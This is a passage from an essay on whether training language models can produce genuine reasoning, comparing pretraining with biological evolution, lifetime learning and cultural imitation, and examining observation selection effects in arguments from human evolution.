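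The bottleneck also applies only to what people are born with. A child who learns column addition stores it in the connections of her brain. She has enough of these to memorise a great many sums, but she usually learns the method anyway. The sceptic can reply that her genes had already inclined her brain to look for methods. The sceptic's case then depends on how much of this inclination is inborn, which psychologists have not settled.

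Selection can improve a language model's score on a puzzle without a genome. In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) made variants of a 7-billion-parameter language model by randomly altering its weights. They scored the variants on a visual puzzle, averaged the weights of the best ones, made new variants from that average, and repeated this many times. On one of 15 puzzles, the score for how closely the model's answer matched the correct grid rose from 0.11 to 0.78. Because they evolved the model for one puzzle at a time, it may have improved without gaining any general skill. The variety of the tests seems to matter more here than whether the process resembles evolution.

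Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a "wild guess" that the models of 2024 are mostly enormous collections of fairly shallow memorised patterns that overlap and interact, with some deeper structures. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, each of which carries out about four operations in sequence, so it can take at most about 500 consecutive steps before it writes a token. Long traces let a model take more steps, and by August 2025 they found the newer models harder to call shallow. They also point out that natural selection has an advantage over gradient descent because it can change how a brain grows, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a fixed design. But developers often change that design between models.

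### Learning from creatures that already reason

The first reasoners had nobody to imitate, whereas a language model learns from the writings of billions of people who could already reason. This difference gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that training on the appearance of reasoning will produce reasoning.

Training on written reasoning may make reasoning easier to acquire. Someone who had to invent algebra alone would probably fail, but many people can learn it from a textbook. "Let's Think Dot by Dot" found that networks could learn to use dots in place of written steps, but that they needed examples with the steps written out to do so.

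The amount of training text may also make reasoning less necessary. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe this text as a "static archive of human thought". They estimate that a person would have to read for about 2,855 years without a break to get through what GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on. A child meets far fewer examples and so has to go beyond them sooner, while a network can more often draw on an example close to the case it is given.

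People also sometimes copy instead of reasoning. When he interviewed Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how skills pass down the generations. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work out all of them by reasoning, so young hunters imitate their elders. Over many generations, a group can arrive at a procedure that works even though no member knows why every step is there. Someone watching a young hunter might think he had reasoned out the procedure, when in fact nobody had.

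A correct procedure in a model's output may come from people's reasoning, people's trial and error, or the model's own reasoning. Changing the circumstances can help tell these apart. A hunter who understands why meat must be prepared a certain way can adapt when he catches a different animal, while one who only copies the steps will probably repeat them.

Human examples can also hold a learner back. AlphaGo learned from records of human Go games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, beat AlphaGo without ever seeing a human game. Sutton takes this as a sign that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) replies that Go is a simple, closed world, and that nobody knows how to set up the same kind of learning for the messiness of ordinary life.

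### Evolution, learning or neither

How much one can infer from human evolution also depends on which part of a model's history corresponds to evolution. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten matched pretraining with what a brain learns during its lifetime by predicting sensations.

Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution, and calls it "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't have learned this by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have given its brain a good starting point. Similarly, an untrained network that wrote random tokens would almost never earn a reward it could learn from. Pretraining gives it somewhere to start. But Karpathy doesn't think the results are alike. He says that developers are not building animals but summoning ghosts, which are imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He suggests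 that these ghosts may turn out to be to animals what planes are to birds.

Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the facts hinder models, which rely on them too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". This would restrict a network in something like the way a small genome restricted us.

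Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro go further and say that pretraining is a form of evolution and shouldn't count as learning. They are defending Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with the basis of a grammar. Some researchers think language models refute this theory, because the models become fluent even though they start without any grammar. If pretraining is evolution, the models show only that a long process of selection can produce grammatical competence, which is compatible with Chomsky's theory.

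Gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight before moving it, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, so comparing each training step to a small mutation fails at an important point. Gradient descent also usually improves a single network, while natural selection acts on many creatures. Ma and colleagues' breeding of random variants is much closer to evolution than pretraining is.

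In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that evolution is a bad analogy for how AI systems gain capabilities. He points out that the animals of one generation together go through many billions of steps of learning and then die. Their young inherit their genes but have to relearn almost everything their parents learned. A network keeps the results of its earlier training, so its training is more like one long life than a series of generations.

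A third view is that evolution, brains and artificial networks all work in much the same way. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) describes evolution as a blind process that fits organisms to their surroundings. Artificial networks, it says, adjust millions of weights until they can interpolate between their training examples, rather than learning simple rules that people could read. The paper suggests that brains may learn by similar brute force and be just as blind to the underlying rules and causes.

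If they are right, a sceptic can't distinguish networks from brains by saying that networks only interpolate. But the proposal is about perception and action. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, for example, uses simulations to argue that this kind of fitting is a viable way of learning to see. It is much less clear that fitting explains how someone checks a proof line by line, following rules that she can state. It might explain her intuition that one line follows from another, and Mercier and Sperber think every argument rests on such intuitions.

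Sutton thinks that nothing in an animal's life corresponds to pretraining. A baby waves her hands and moves her eyes to see what happens, and nobody shows her which eye movements to make. He regards school as an exception that theories of learning can ignore, since squirrels learn all about their world without it. When Patel brought up the seal hunters, Sutton agreed that people imitate, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error and learning to predict.

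That small addition is very important for reasoning, because squirrels don't write proofs and people learn to write them largely from other people. Sutton's more plausible point is that a child has spent years learning what her actions do before she starts to imitate arguments, while a network has not. This fits the child development cases, in which the learners could already draw some conclusions.

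Neither evolution nor lifetime learning is a close match for pretraining. Pretraining resembles evolution in that it supplies a starting point, and lifetime learning in that it stores facts directly. Unlike both, it uses other minds' finished writing as its material. If an estimate of how likely models are to reason depends on choosing one of these comparisons, we should therefore be cautious about it.

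### Why reasoners find that evolution produced reasoners

Even if the two processes matched perfectly, the human case would be poor evidence of how often such a process leads to reasoning. Creatures that evolved to reason will always find that evolution produced reasoners on their planet, however rarely it does so. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations require an observer. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that people overlook this effect when they argue, as they often have, that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, capable engineers should be able to produce it too.

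Suppose there are a million planets like Earth. If evolution produces reasoners on one in 10 of them, 100,000 planets have reasoners. If it does so on one in 100,000, only 10 planets do. A visitor from elsewhere who lands on a planet at random and finds reasoners has strong evidence for the first hypothesis, because

P(reasoners here | common) / P(reasoners here | rare) = 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000

If she began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now favour the first by 10,000 to one.

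The inhabitants, by contrast, all find reasoners on their own planet whichever hypothesis is true. For them both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and even odds stay even. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that observers would see the same thing even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

This calculation assumes that there are enough planets for reasoners to appear somewhere under either hypothesis, and that the inhabitants learn nothing from the fact that they exist. Some philosophers reject the second assumption and hold that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. On that view, the inhabitants can favour the first hypothesis by 10,000 to one, because it implies 100,000 inhabited planets rather than 10. Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways of reasoning about this and conclude that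 observation selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

Other animals provide evidence that is less open to the selection effect, because we would exist even if octopuses were unintelligent. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved impressive abilities from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. Shulman lists three possible explanations in a set of slides. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor. Second, the step from a crow's intelligence to ours may be very improbable. Third, the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually promising, in which case the selection effect returns, because we could only have evolved from an ancestor with such a nervous system.

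The second possibility matters most for reasoning. Mercier and Sperber see no evidence that any other animal reasons in their sense. If they are right, the intelligence of octopuses is evidence of how readily evolution produces problem-solvers, but not of how readily it turns them into reasoners. On a looser account like Buckner's, some of these animals may already reason, which would better support the idea that evolution readily produces reasoners.

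We could only have evolved on a planet where natural selection produced reasoners, so we can't tell from our own case how often it does. But we would exist whether or not any artificial network had learned to reason, so researchers can train a hundred networks in the same way and count how many learn a general method. They have to report the failures too, since otherwise readers will see only the successes, as we do with evolution.
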